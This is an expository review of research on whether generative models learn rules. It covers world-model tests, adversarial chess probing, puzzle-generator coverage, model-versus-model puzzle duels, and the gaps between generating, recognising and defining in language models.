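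Most tests of sequence models check whether the next step is valid. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect 4 to show that passing such a test can be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In this version, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move whenever no column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program's next move is certain to be legal on more than 99% of possible boards.

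The program would fail if someone followed it for long enough, because two boards that allow the same next move may differ in what they allow later. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

- The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation, such as two orders of play that give the same board. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different situations. The model should allow the continuations that are valid after one and not after the other, and only in the right case.

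They applied these tests to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the street map has 4,580 intersections. For each ride, the training data contained only an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of rides followed the shortest routes, a second followed routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third wandered at random.

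| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location readable from the network | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of trips it completed validly fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%.

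They also tried to draw the map implied by the directions from the model trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

A model trained only on efficient routes may score low on distinction partly because it lacks breadth, like the model that never lowers a number. A model counts as allowing a turn only if it gives the turn a probability above 1%, and a model that has seen only efficient routes may give wasteful turns less than that, even where the street exists. This doesn't explain the results of the model trained on random routes, which distinguished different situations almost perfectly but treated the same situation inconsistently half the time.

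Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests, while one trained on artificial games did well, although the two scored about equally on the usual checks. The researchers also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it was rarely consistent about which further clues were possible, scoring 21% on compression. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

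#### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small networks on records of chess games and had opponents play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent considered each of its legal moves and picked the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal move.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary testing, but a player with a 99.75% rate would get through 60 moves without an illegal one in only 86% of games. A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against the strongest opponent and in 67% against one that played random legal moves.

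One network, trained on 16 million games between people, seemed much more robust when games began with openings from the training data. The strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40% of those games. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random legal moves instead, it succeeded in 86%. Familiar positions had apparently protected the network, much as a generator that makes only plain puzzles avoids the cases it would get wrong.

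Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. No rule of chess changes at that point, but these networks behaved as if one did, which makes them a very close real-world analogue of quus.

The study also bears on the claim that a model contains information that functions as the rule. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple reader to recover the position of the pieces from each network's internal activity. They then looked at illegal moves by the three networks trained to predict the next move on the largest datasets, in games where the opponent had tried to mislead this reader. In 81% to 86% of cases, the recovered position showed that the move was illegal. In those cases, the network contained the information needed to avoid the mistake but didn't use it, so finding such information inside a puzzle generator wouldn't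 show that it guides the puzzles.

### Measuring the coverage of a puzzle generator

A matrix format makes the range of valid puzzles explicit, so a tester can count what a puzzle generator leaves out. The simplest method is to sort the puzzles by the choices that the rule leaves open, such as the step in a progression. For 400 requests, the table compares what a generator that chooses evenly among the 936 possible matrices would be expected to produce with what a hypothetical narrower generator might produce.

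| Step along each row | Even choice | Narrower generator |
|---|---|---|
| Up one | 147 | 260 |
| Up two | 53 | 90 |
| Down one | 147 | 50 |
| Down two | 53 | 0 |

All 400 puzzles from the narrower generator are valid. Its average coverage might look respectable even though none of the puzzles uses "down two". The tester should therefore report the worst-covered group as well as the total, as with Kleinberg and Wei's local measure. The tester should also sort the puzzles by layout and attribute, because a generator might lower numbers by two in one layout and never in another.

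An empty group doesn't prove that the generator can't produce such puzzles. If 0.75% of its progressions fell by two, a sample of 400 would include at least one about 95% of the time. So if the sample has none, the true share is probably below 0.75%.

For a small family of puzzles, the tester can also count how many different puzzles a generator produces. After 3,000 requests, a generator that chooses evenly from 936 matrices will have produced about 96% of them, while one that only raises numbers by one can never produce more than 37%, however many requests it gets.

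Most families are too large for this, but repeats give a rough estimate of the range:

estimated range = number of pairs in the sample ÷ number of pairs that match

A sample of 100 puzzles contains 4,950 pairs. About five pairs should match if the generator draws evenly from 936 puzzles, and about 14 if it draws evenly from 343. A generator that produces some puzzles much more often than others will give more matching pairs, so the estimate measures the range it uses in practice, which may be smaller than the range it can produce.

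Vafa and colleagues' tests can also be adapted to a model that writes its panels in order. After a first row of (1, 2, 3) or (4, 5, 6), a second row that starts with 2 should continue with 3 and 4. After (1, 3, 5), it should continue with 4 and 6. A model that continues the second row differently after (1, 2, 3) than after (4, 5, 6), or the same way after (1, 3, 5) as after the other two, isn't keeping track of the step between numbers.

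If a model never makes a certain kind of puzzle unprompted, the tester can supply the beginning of one to check whether the model has learned too narrow a rule or just habitually makes a narrow range of puzzles. The beginning must have a valid continuation. If the first row rises by one, for example, the second can't start with eight objects, because its last panel would need ten, which is too many. The tester could instead supply the row (9, 7, 5) and ask the model to complete the matrix as a progression. If the model continues with (8, 6, 4) and (7, 5, 3), it can apply the falling form of the rule and just didn't use it unprompted. If it continues with (6, 7, 8), it has treated the row as if progressions could only rise.

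## Whether making a puzzle requires being able to solve it

If setting a puzzle involved all the work of solving it, a model that made valid puzzles would have to be a good solver too. The idea is old. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians made their names in public duels in which they set problems for each other. A challenger could set problems of any difficulty, provided he could solve them himself. Niccolò Tartaglia's win over Antonio Maria Fior revealed that Tartaglia had found a general method for solving cubic equations. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) bases a test of language models on these duels.

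Making up a cubic equation is much weaker evidence of knowing a method for solving cubics than solving one is, because the author can choose the answer first. If x is 3, then x³ + 6x is 45, so the author can write a fair problem, "Solve x³ + 6x = 45", using only multiplication and addition.

### Puzzles built around a known answer

The 3 in this example is a planted solution, an answer that the maker fixes before building the puzzle around it. A factoring puzzle can be made the same way. The maker multiplies the primes 1,009 and 1,013 to get 1,022,117, and the solver has to find the two primes. Making the puzzle takes one multiplication, but a solver who tries the primes in order will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009. A computer can multiply primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

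Scrambling a Rubik's cube to make a puzzle takes even less skill. Someone who has never solved one can turn the faces of a solved cube at random. If they wrote down the turns, they could solve the cube by undoing them in reverse order, without knowing a general method for solving cubes.

Language models also build puzzles around solutions they already have. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 hid the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1 as a divisor of a much larger number, and its opponent, Grok 4.20, failed to find it. But the maker still has to calculate correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. Its intended answer was 123,456, but the fifth power of that number leaves a remainder of 995,348.

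Planting guarantees that an answer exists. It doesn't settle everything else a good puzzle needs:

| Puzzle | How the maker plants the answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Multiply two primes | Whether the product is hard to factor |
| Rubik's cube | Scramble a solved cube | How short the shortest solution is |
| Sudoku | Fill the grid, then remove digits | Whether another grid fits the clues |
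| Matrix | Choose a rule, draw the panels, hide the last | Whether another rule gives a different answer |

A factoring puzzle automatically has a unique answer, because every whole number above one has only one set of prime factors, but the maker still has to make it difficult. For example, 1,022,117 is 1,011² − 2², or (1,011 − 2) × (1,011 + 2), so a solver who looks for a difference of two squares finds the primes at once. To avoid products like this, the maker has to know how people factor numbers.

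Making a Sudoku puzzle involves solving, because removing digits from a full grid may leave more than one solution. A careful generator removes one digit at a time, runs a solver after each removal and puts the digit back if the solver finds another solution, so most of the work is solving.

A maker who skips such a check may overlook an easier answer. Another of DeepSeek V3.2's puzzles was to find a number that a certain encryption step leaves unchanged. The model had worked out the answer 233,341,700,023, which takes some number theory to find. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also works because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

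In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026) made matching puzzles whose answers they already had. They started from "Rosetta Stone" puzzles in the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. These puzzles show sentences in an unfamiliar language beside their English translations and ask the solver to translate more. The researchers added the official answers to the list and shuffled the English side, so that the solver must match each sentence to its translation. A puzzle about Gilbertese, a language of Kiribati, has 12 sentences and therefore about 479 million possible matchings, but making it required no knowledge of Gilbertese.

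Shuffling can't ensure that a puzzle has enough clues to be solved. If a puzzle includes "the cat sleeps" and "the dog sleeps", and neither animal appears anywhere else, the solver can't tell which is which. Majmudar and colleagues converted 96 puzzles and tested 16 on two experienced high-school solvers, in eight groups by topic and difficulty. The solvers averaged 96% or more in six groups and 50% in the other two. In one of those two, the harder puzzles about word structure, GPT-5 averaged 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0%. Someone who only shuffles the sentences can't tell whether that group includes a puzzle with too few clues or just a very hard one.

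### Applying a rule and finding one

A matrix made from a stated rule also has a planted solution. A model asked for "the number of objects rises by one along each row" can choose a starting number for each row and count up. Someone solving (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, ?) has to notice that the number of objects matters, try relations until one fits both complete rows, and then count up to five. Because the maker is given the rule that the solver has to find, success at making matrices from stated rules doesn't establish that a model can solve them.

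A valid matrix must have only one answer, but a puzzle maker can usually avoid rival answers by luck, without thinking like a solver. A program that picks the starting numbers at random avoids a clash between progression and addition in at least 48 puzzles out of 49, even if it never checks for addition.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, measured the two abilities on the same problems. They changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, or reversing the digits of every number before adding and of the result afterwards. Under the reversal rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1, which is 322, so the answer is 223. Some prompts stated the rule, while others gave only worked examples from which the model had to infer it.

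Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, answered 81.7% of the questions correctly when given the rule and no examples, but only 51.3% when given 512 examples and no rule. The second score overstates how well it found the rule, because ordinary arithmetic also gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. Without those questions, the scores were 81.7% and 44.1%. GPT-5 was much better at finding rules, scoring 87.7% with 512 examples on the full set.

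O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found the opposite gap. In one, language models inferred unfamiliar rules well but struggled to apply them. In the other, models had trouble following rules they had proposed themselves. A tester interested in both abilities therefore has to test each separately.

Language puzzles usually require both finding a rule and applying it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) isolates finding the rule and reports that models already struggle with that. When they couldn't recall facts about the language, they defaulted to the pattern most common across languages. The paper suggests pairing this test with one in which the model applies a stated rule, which would show whether a failure comes from finding the rule or applying it.

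#### What each direction costs in general

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) compares three tasks involving a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings of symbols are valid. A generator has the grammar and produces a string. A recogniser has the grammar and a string, and must decide whether the string is valid. An inference procedure has only example strings and must find the grammar. The equivalent tasks for puzzles are making a puzzle from a stated rule, checking one, and working out the rule behind one.

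Generating a string takes effort in proportion to the number of steps in its derivation, whatever the type of grammar. The cost of recognition depends heavily on the type:

| Type of grammar | Cost of checking a string of length *n* | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | *n* | 2 times the work |
| Context-free, standard method | *n*³ | 8 times |
| Context-free, fastest known method | about *n*^2.37 | About 5 times |
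| Tree-adjoining (a richer type used in linguistics) | *n*⁶ | 64 times |
| Context-sensitive | Exponential with known methods | No fixed multiple |
| Unrestricted | No method always gives an answer | – |

Recognising a string from a context-free grammar takes more work than generating one because the recogniser has to find the phrase boundaries, which the generator sets as it writes. The standard recognition method considers every substring (roughly *n*² of them in a string of length *n*) and every place to split each substring in two (up to *n* places).

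The figure for generation covers only derivations that finish. Finding such a derivation can be hard for context-sensitive grammars, because no program can decide for every such grammar whether it produces any strings.

Peyrichou argues that "generation is easy" is misleading for another reason. A recogniser must handle any string it receives, while an unconstrained generator can produce an easy one. When the output must also carry a particular meaning or fit a particular format, generation can be as hard as recognition or harder. For some constraints it is NP-complete, as is finding a second solution to a Sudoku. Matrix rules are simple enough that a short program can make or check a puzzle instantly, but the maker has far less freedom when the matrix must also have one answer, no shortcut and a chosen difficulty.

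Using the same rules for both analysis and generation can also expose mistakes in them. Peyrichou reports an experiment by Goodman and Bond with a large grammar that linguists had built for analysing sentences. Using it to generate sentences as well revealed gaps that had not shown up in analysis, and this testing increased the grammar's coverage by 18%.

### Duels between language models

The Token Games adds a strict requirement that an opponent fail to solve the puzzle. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns True for a correct answer and False for anything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one that returns True for two whole numbers *u* and *v* if *u*² − 61*v*² = 1 and *v* is above 10¹⁷. A computer can check an answer immediately, but reading the function doesn't reveal one.

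A round works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then submits a function and its own answer.
2. If the function rejects that answer, the solver scores a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise, the solver sees the function and tries to find any answer it accepts.
4. If the solver fails, the proposer scores. If the solver succeeds, the round is a draw.

Henniger and Poesia entered 16 models, two of which also played in a version limited to low reasoning effort, making 18 contestants. Each pair of contestants played six duels, for a total of 918. A duel had 14 rounds with alternating roles, so each contestant proposed 714 puzzles across all its duels. Both sides could see the earlier puzzles and results, and the puzzles became slightly harder as the duels went on.

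Good solvers tended to be good proposers, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two win rates. But proposers won only 16.3% of rounds. In the rest, they either submitted a wrong answer to their own puzzle or failed to stump the opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8% of its rounds as proposer, although it solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received. Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them.

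#### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

That conclusion depends on what counts as a good puzzle. Under these rules, a proposer can win a round only if another model fails to solve its puzzle. Solvers answered 77.4% of the valid puzzles, so proposers could have won at most 22.6% of those rounds. If every model became a perfect solver, every proposer's win rate would drop to zero, however good its puzzles were.

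Of all the puzzles, 55.6% were valid but the opponent solved them, and 28.2% came with a wrong answer. So 71.8% were valid, not far below the 77.4% success rate for solving. The requirement to defeat the opponent accounts for about 55 of the 61 percentage points between the success rates for solving and proposing.

| Contestant | Puzzles with a correct answer | Puzzles that beat the opponent | Valid puzzles it solved |
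|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 60.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 38.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 33.6% | 9.5% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 1.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| All 18 | 71.8% | 16.3% | 77.4% |

Haiku was better at making valid puzzles than at solving puzzles. It lost as a proposer because its puzzles were easy. Three other models later solved 96% of them, compared with 23% of GPT-5.4's.

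GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. With less time to reason, its solving rate fell by only eight points, but the share of its puzzles with a correct answer fell from 90.3% to 33.6%. It evidently kept attempting ambitious puzzles without the reasoning needed to get them right. So the validity rates don't measure only ability either, because the contest rewards risk, and a model could avoid that risk by asking for a number equal to five every time.

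Ranking the 18 contestants by their share of valid puzzles, instead of by their wins, lowers the correlation with solving from 0.81 to about 0.57. Haiku and low-effort GPT-5.5 cause most of the drop, and without them the correlation is about 0.87. Better solvers generally made fewer mistakes in their own puzzles, but the exceptions are too large to infer one ability from the other in a particular model.

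#### Winning with puzzles the author can't solve

The strongest proposers relied heavily on problems that are easy to plant. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and about half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The three extra models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of the digit-manipulation puzzles.

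Henniger and Poesia also gave each model its own valid puzzles to solve again without its notes. The models solved 90% of them overall, and GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own. In 99 of its 431 wins, GPT-5.4 won with a puzzle that it then failed to solve, as did Claude Opus 4.8 in 74 of its 205 wins. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a puzzle is beyond a model, but in these cases making the puzzle didn't include solving it.

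In the other three-quarters of its wins, GPT-5.4 could solve the puzzle that had beaten its opponent, so planting explains only part of its success. In the AutoCode system, models also wrote sound problems that they couldn't solve. Zhou and colleagues, who built the system, found that models are good at recombining known algorithms but struggle to introduce new kinds of reasoning.

### Puzzles made of words

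In The Token Games, a computer can check every answer. Word puzzles are harder to check, and models have done worse at making them, although the published tests used models that are now old.

*Solving and Generating NPR Sunday Puzzles with Large Language Models* (Zhao and Anderson, 2023) used puzzles from a weekly US public radio segment. A typical puzzle asks for a country whose name has the same consonants as "mingle", in the same order (Mongolia). GPT-3.5 solved 50.2% of 558 puzzles. The researchers then showed GPT-3.5 five examples at a time and had it write 22 new puzzles, each with a rule, a question and an answer.

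When GPT-3.5 tried its own puzzles, it repeated its original answer to 17 of the 22. Only six of those answers obeyed the rule GPT-3.5 had written, and those six puzzles were trivial. One asked the player to split "DelawareHawk" into a US state and an animal. The fact that GPT-3.5 repeated an answer was therefore poor evidence that the puzzle was valid.

Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, tested models that were already strong solvers. OpenAI's o1 beat the average human contestant on most types of puzzle, except the harder ones about writing systems. Some of that success probably came from knowing the languages. One puzzle gave place names in the Georgian alphabet, from which a solver could work out that one word reads "Sakartvelo". o1 answered "Georgia", the country's English name, which a solver could not have deduced from the letters.

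For the generation test, GPT-4o and o1 wrote beginner-level puzzles about Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. Their prompts contained principles of good puzzle design and zero, one or four example puzzles. This gave 18 puzzles, which the researchers sorted as follows:

| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Valid | 6 |
| Needs knowledge that the puzzle doesn't provide | 7 |
| Asks only for phrases already translated in the examples | 4 |
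| Gets the grammar of the language wrong | 1 |

Only one puzzle misstated the language, so the models mostly knew the rules they were writing about. They usually failed by misjudging what a solver would need. For example, one Spanish puzzle introduced only adjectives but required phrases with nouns and articles. A model that already knows Spanish can answer such a question and may not notice that the puzzle omits the necessary words. This problem doesn't arise for a matrix generator if its solvers already know the shapes and possible relations.

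Three successful Olympiad contestants tried three of the 18 puzzles. All of them solved the Spanish puzzle, but they already knew some Spanish. The Greek puzzle lacked necessary information, and they got only one answer right between them. On the Gujarati puzzle, one contestant got everything right, another got everything wrong, and the third gave up because the number of speakers in the dialogue was inconsistent. The researchers had classed the Gujarati puzzle as one that only repeats its examples, so a badly written puzzle can confuse an expert even when its examples contain the answers.

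People can like a puzzle without noticing such faults. In *The Task Task*, Chu, Hu and Ullman (2024) had people and GPT-4 invent challenges for a game show. Raters scored the two sets similarly for creativity, originality, fun and difficulty, although GPT-4's challenges were shorter and linked ideas that were less closely related. High ratings show that a challenge sounds good, but someone has to attempt it to find out whether it works.

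### What people's problems reveal about the people

Psychologists have also used Raven's matrices to compare how people solve puzzles with how they make them. Jaarsveld, Lachmann and van Leeuwen (2013), in *The Impact of Problem Space on Reasoning*, report two studies, one of 511 children aged 4 to 12 and one of 205 aged 6 to 10. The children first took a Raven test, then received an empty matrix and had to invent a puzzle that would be as hard as possible for others.

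Across all ages, the children's scores on the two tasks showed no significant correlation. In the second study, the researchers scored the relations in each invented matrix separately from its other features. This score correlated with solving at only 0.192, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Children often solved one kind of puzzle and then made another. The youngest solved most types of relation in the test but tended to arrange their own pictures by personal associations that nobody could deduce.

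These results don't apply directly to making puzzles from stated rules, because the children had to invent the rule as well as the panels. The scoring also gave credit for complex relations even in incomplete matrices, so a high score doesn't mean the child made a valid puzzle. But the studies show that people who can find a rule in someone else's puzzle may not use it in their own.

*Creative reasoning across developmental levels* (Jaarsveld, Lachmann and van Leeuwen, 2012) describes a 1984 experiment in which Smilansky gave students the last two sets of Raven's standard test and then had them create an item. No student who scored low on the test scored high on the created item. This suggests that people need to be able to solve such puzzles before they can invent good ones, though being able to solve them isn't enough. The finding concerns people who invent their own rules and may not hold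 for a trained network. In the GenRAVEN study, for example, the diffusion models were better than GPT2-M at making consistent matrices but worse at completing them.

Mathematics teachers use problem posing, in which students write or alter problems, to encourage mathematical thinking and understanding. Students have to decide what information to include, what to ask and what reasoning the answer should require, but they can still pose problems that are much too hard for them to solve. One exercise describes a cashier who owes a customer $1.82 and has only half-dollars, dimes and pennies. A student could ask how many ways there are to make the change without being able to do the systematic counting needed to find all 46.

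In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2027), twenty graduate students wrote problems from this exercise and another, then revised them with advice from GPT-4o. Depending on the condition, GPT-4o either asked two guiding questions or supplied two rewritten versions of the problem. The students' problems improved more when they saw rewritten versions, with clear differences in novelty and clarity but not in accuracy or in how much thinking the problem demanded.

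Sharmin and colleagues don't treat the improved problems as evidence that the students had become better at posing problems, because some of the improvement may have come directly from GPT-4o. The same caution applies when a model writes puzzles with worked examples in its prompt, or with a checker that reports its mistakes. To find out what the model can do by itself, a tester would have to ask for new puzzles without that help.

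## Whether generating, defining and recognising go together

Someone who can write a haiku can usually recognise one and say how many syllables each line needs. A teacher who sees a student write a correct haiku can therefore expect the student to do well on related questions without asking them all. A tester who treats a valid puzzle as a sign that a model has learned the rule makes a similar assumption. But in The Token Games, models that were good at posing puzzles or at solving them were sometimes not good at both, so it isn't safe to assume that making, recognising and defining go together in models.

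People can usually recognise something before they can produce it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children, which found that children typically understand forms of language before they can produce them. Producing language is harder because a speaker has to choose the words and put them together, while a listener can often rely on context. A person who can produce a form can normally understand it too.

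Making a valid example of a rule is better evidence that someone can recognise other examples than that they can define the rule. The children in Berko's experiment could make new plurals, but even many adults couldn't state the rule.

### A paradox in the models of 2023

*The Generative AI Paradox* tested whether generating and understanding go together in models as they do in people. Its hypothesis is that if a person and a model are equally good at generating something, the person will be clearly better at understanding it. The hypothesis could hold even for a model that recognises good answers more often than it writes them, because it compares the model's understanding with a person's.

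The study used two kinds of test. In a selective test, the model writes an answer to a task and separately picks the right answer to the same task from a list. In an interrogative test, the model answers questions about its own output. For example, GPT-4's story about three friends building a house mentioned years of "sketching designs", but GPT-4 then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

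The selective tests covered 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. On ten of them, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at selecting them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those ten.

GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of an article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was 100% when the wrong summaries were off topic but 19% when they were subtly wrong, whereas people's accuracy stayed high. GPT-4's perfect score on the easy version was therefore poor evidence that it could recognise a good summary. A score on a matrix test can likewise depend more on the answer choices than on the solver's ability.

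The other parts of the study are weaker evidence. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer questions about their own writing. For images, they compared pictures made by Midjourney with the answers of separate recognition systems such as CLIP, so a mismatch doesn't show that a single network can have one ability without the other.

### Later models often judge better than they make

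Several later studies found the opposite gap. Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models on both producing and judging answers in three language tasks. In one task, the question contains a false assumption, as in "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that France has no king. Many models were much better at judging such answers than at giving them, and judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict answering it correctly.

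Part of that gap arises because the judging prompt for this task stated the false assumption, so the model didn't have to detect it. Only three of the 14 models were tested on this task, because people hadn't already graded any answers from the others.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that training can separate the ability to produce a fact from the ability to verify it. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. During training, they tested whether a model could name the cure, and whether it would accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts also declined faster than their ability to verify them.

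The researchers then replaced each answer with a new one and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both the old and the new as correct. A tester who only had the models produce answers would have missed this. The models were learning facts rather than rules, but a puzzle generator could have the same problem for the same reason. The new training data didn't mark the old answers as wrong, and a generator trained only on valid puzzles never learns that any puzzle is invalid. This may be why GenVP solved puzzles so poorly when its training left out the spoiled ones.

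Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make something and then judge it in a separate prompt. The tests covered 491 concepts. The scores run from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement:

| What the model made and then judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| A deliberately invalid example | 0.67 |
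| A list of true examples | 0.60 |

If a model that guessed would agree with itself half the time, a score of 0.89 means that a model accepted its own valid example about 19 times in 20, and 0.67 means that it rejected its own invalid example about five times in six. A tendency to say yes would produce this kind of difference, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate that tendency from consistency.

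A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves most often were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified in models' answers. This pattern held between models but not between concepts within a model, so it rests on only ten cases. It is plausible, though, because a model that consistently misunderstands a concept will make bad examples and then approve them.

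The best model at producing answers is not necessarily the best at checking them. *UQ* (2025), a study of unsolved questions, reports that OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking answers, although Gemini was better at producing them.

### What a test made for people assumes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and each misunderstanding produces consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single attempt reveals the mistake.

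They call a minimal set of questions a keystone if only a person who has the concept right could answer all of them correctly. Suppose the rule is "the number of objects rises by one along each row", and people misunderstand it in only two ways. Some accept a rise of any size, and others look at the columns instead of the rows. The tester can catch both by asking whether each of these matrices obeys the rule:

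- (1, 3, 4), (2, 3, 6), (1, 5, 7)
- (4, 1, 6), (5, 2, 7), (6, 3, 8)

Neither matrix follows the rule. People who accept any increase will wrongly approve the upper one, and people who look at the columns will wrongly approve the lower one. Anyone who rejects both must have the right rule.

A model could pass this test with a misunderstanding that no person has. If it had learned "rises by one, unless the objects are circles", it would still reject both matrices when their panels contain triangles. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, in which a model answers every keystone question correctly but has the wrong concept.

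They also state when the test works. Let F_h be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, and F_l the set of all the ways models do. A keystone for people is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, though the weaker condition that F_l contains nothing outside F_h is enough. When Kripke's sceptic asks what rules out "quus", a tester can reply that no person turns out to mean it, but can't yet say the same about models.

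#### Failure rates after a correct definition

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The keystone was a definition, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
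|---|---|---|
| Classifying: does this example fit the concept? | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating: make an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing: change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The models gave more wrong answers when generating than when classifying, even though the reported failure rate is highest for classifying. That rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because a model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time, and doubling gives a model that always guesses a failure rate of 1. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, wrong answers in 28% of cases mean that it didn't know in about 55%. But if some of its wrong answers come from a firm misconception, the doubled figure is too high.

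A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three failure rates, which is correct only for classifying. Its stronger objection is that the study didn't test people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But some tasks were hard, such as constructing a game with a set number of players in which only certain players have a dominant strategy. People who can define a dominant strategy would also fail some of these tasks, and without a human score we can't tell how unusual a 40% failure rate is.

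The study also measured how often models contradicted themselves about their own examples, again doubling the rate so that 1 means no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Long reasoning may have made DeepSeek-R1 consistent, but it still failed 39% of the requests to generate examples of concepts it had defined correctly.

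### Five tests of the same rule

In PotARCin, Beger and colleagues adapted this approach to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC has two advantages over haikus and game theory. A model can define a rule by writing a program, which the tester can run, and a verifier program can decide whether an example is valid. In every test, the model sees the task's original example pairs and has to infer the rule from them:

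| Test | What the model must do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Correct outputs for the original pairs, about 250 stored pairs and 50 fresh ones |
| Classification | Say which of five more pairs follow the rule | All five judgements are correct |
| Generation | Make a new pair | The verifier turns the model's input grid into its output grid |
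| Editing | Repair a faulty pair | The same, with at most 70% of the cells in each grid changed |
| Inversion | Find an input that leads to a given output | The verifier turns that input into the given output |

About 71% of the pairs in the classification test are faulty. Some contain mistakes that people made when trying to solve the task. Others come from a verifier with part of its code removed, from mixing up two valid pairs, from a similar task or from recolouring a patch of cells.

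Beger and colleagues ran each test in a new conversation, so a model couldn't refer to its earlier answers. They tested five models twice on the 400 public tasks. The table gives the percentage of passes, with the ordinary ARC test for comparison.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ARC test | 84.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 72.9 |
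| Definition | 73.6 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 56.6 |
| Classification | 83.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 42.4 |
| Generation | 77.2 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| Editing | 84.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Inversion | 85.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| **All five tests** | **46.6** | **58.2** | **37.6** | **38.6** | **20.6** |
| All five, if passes were independent | 34.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
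| All five, if passes overlapped fully | 73.6 | 75.9 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 42.4 |

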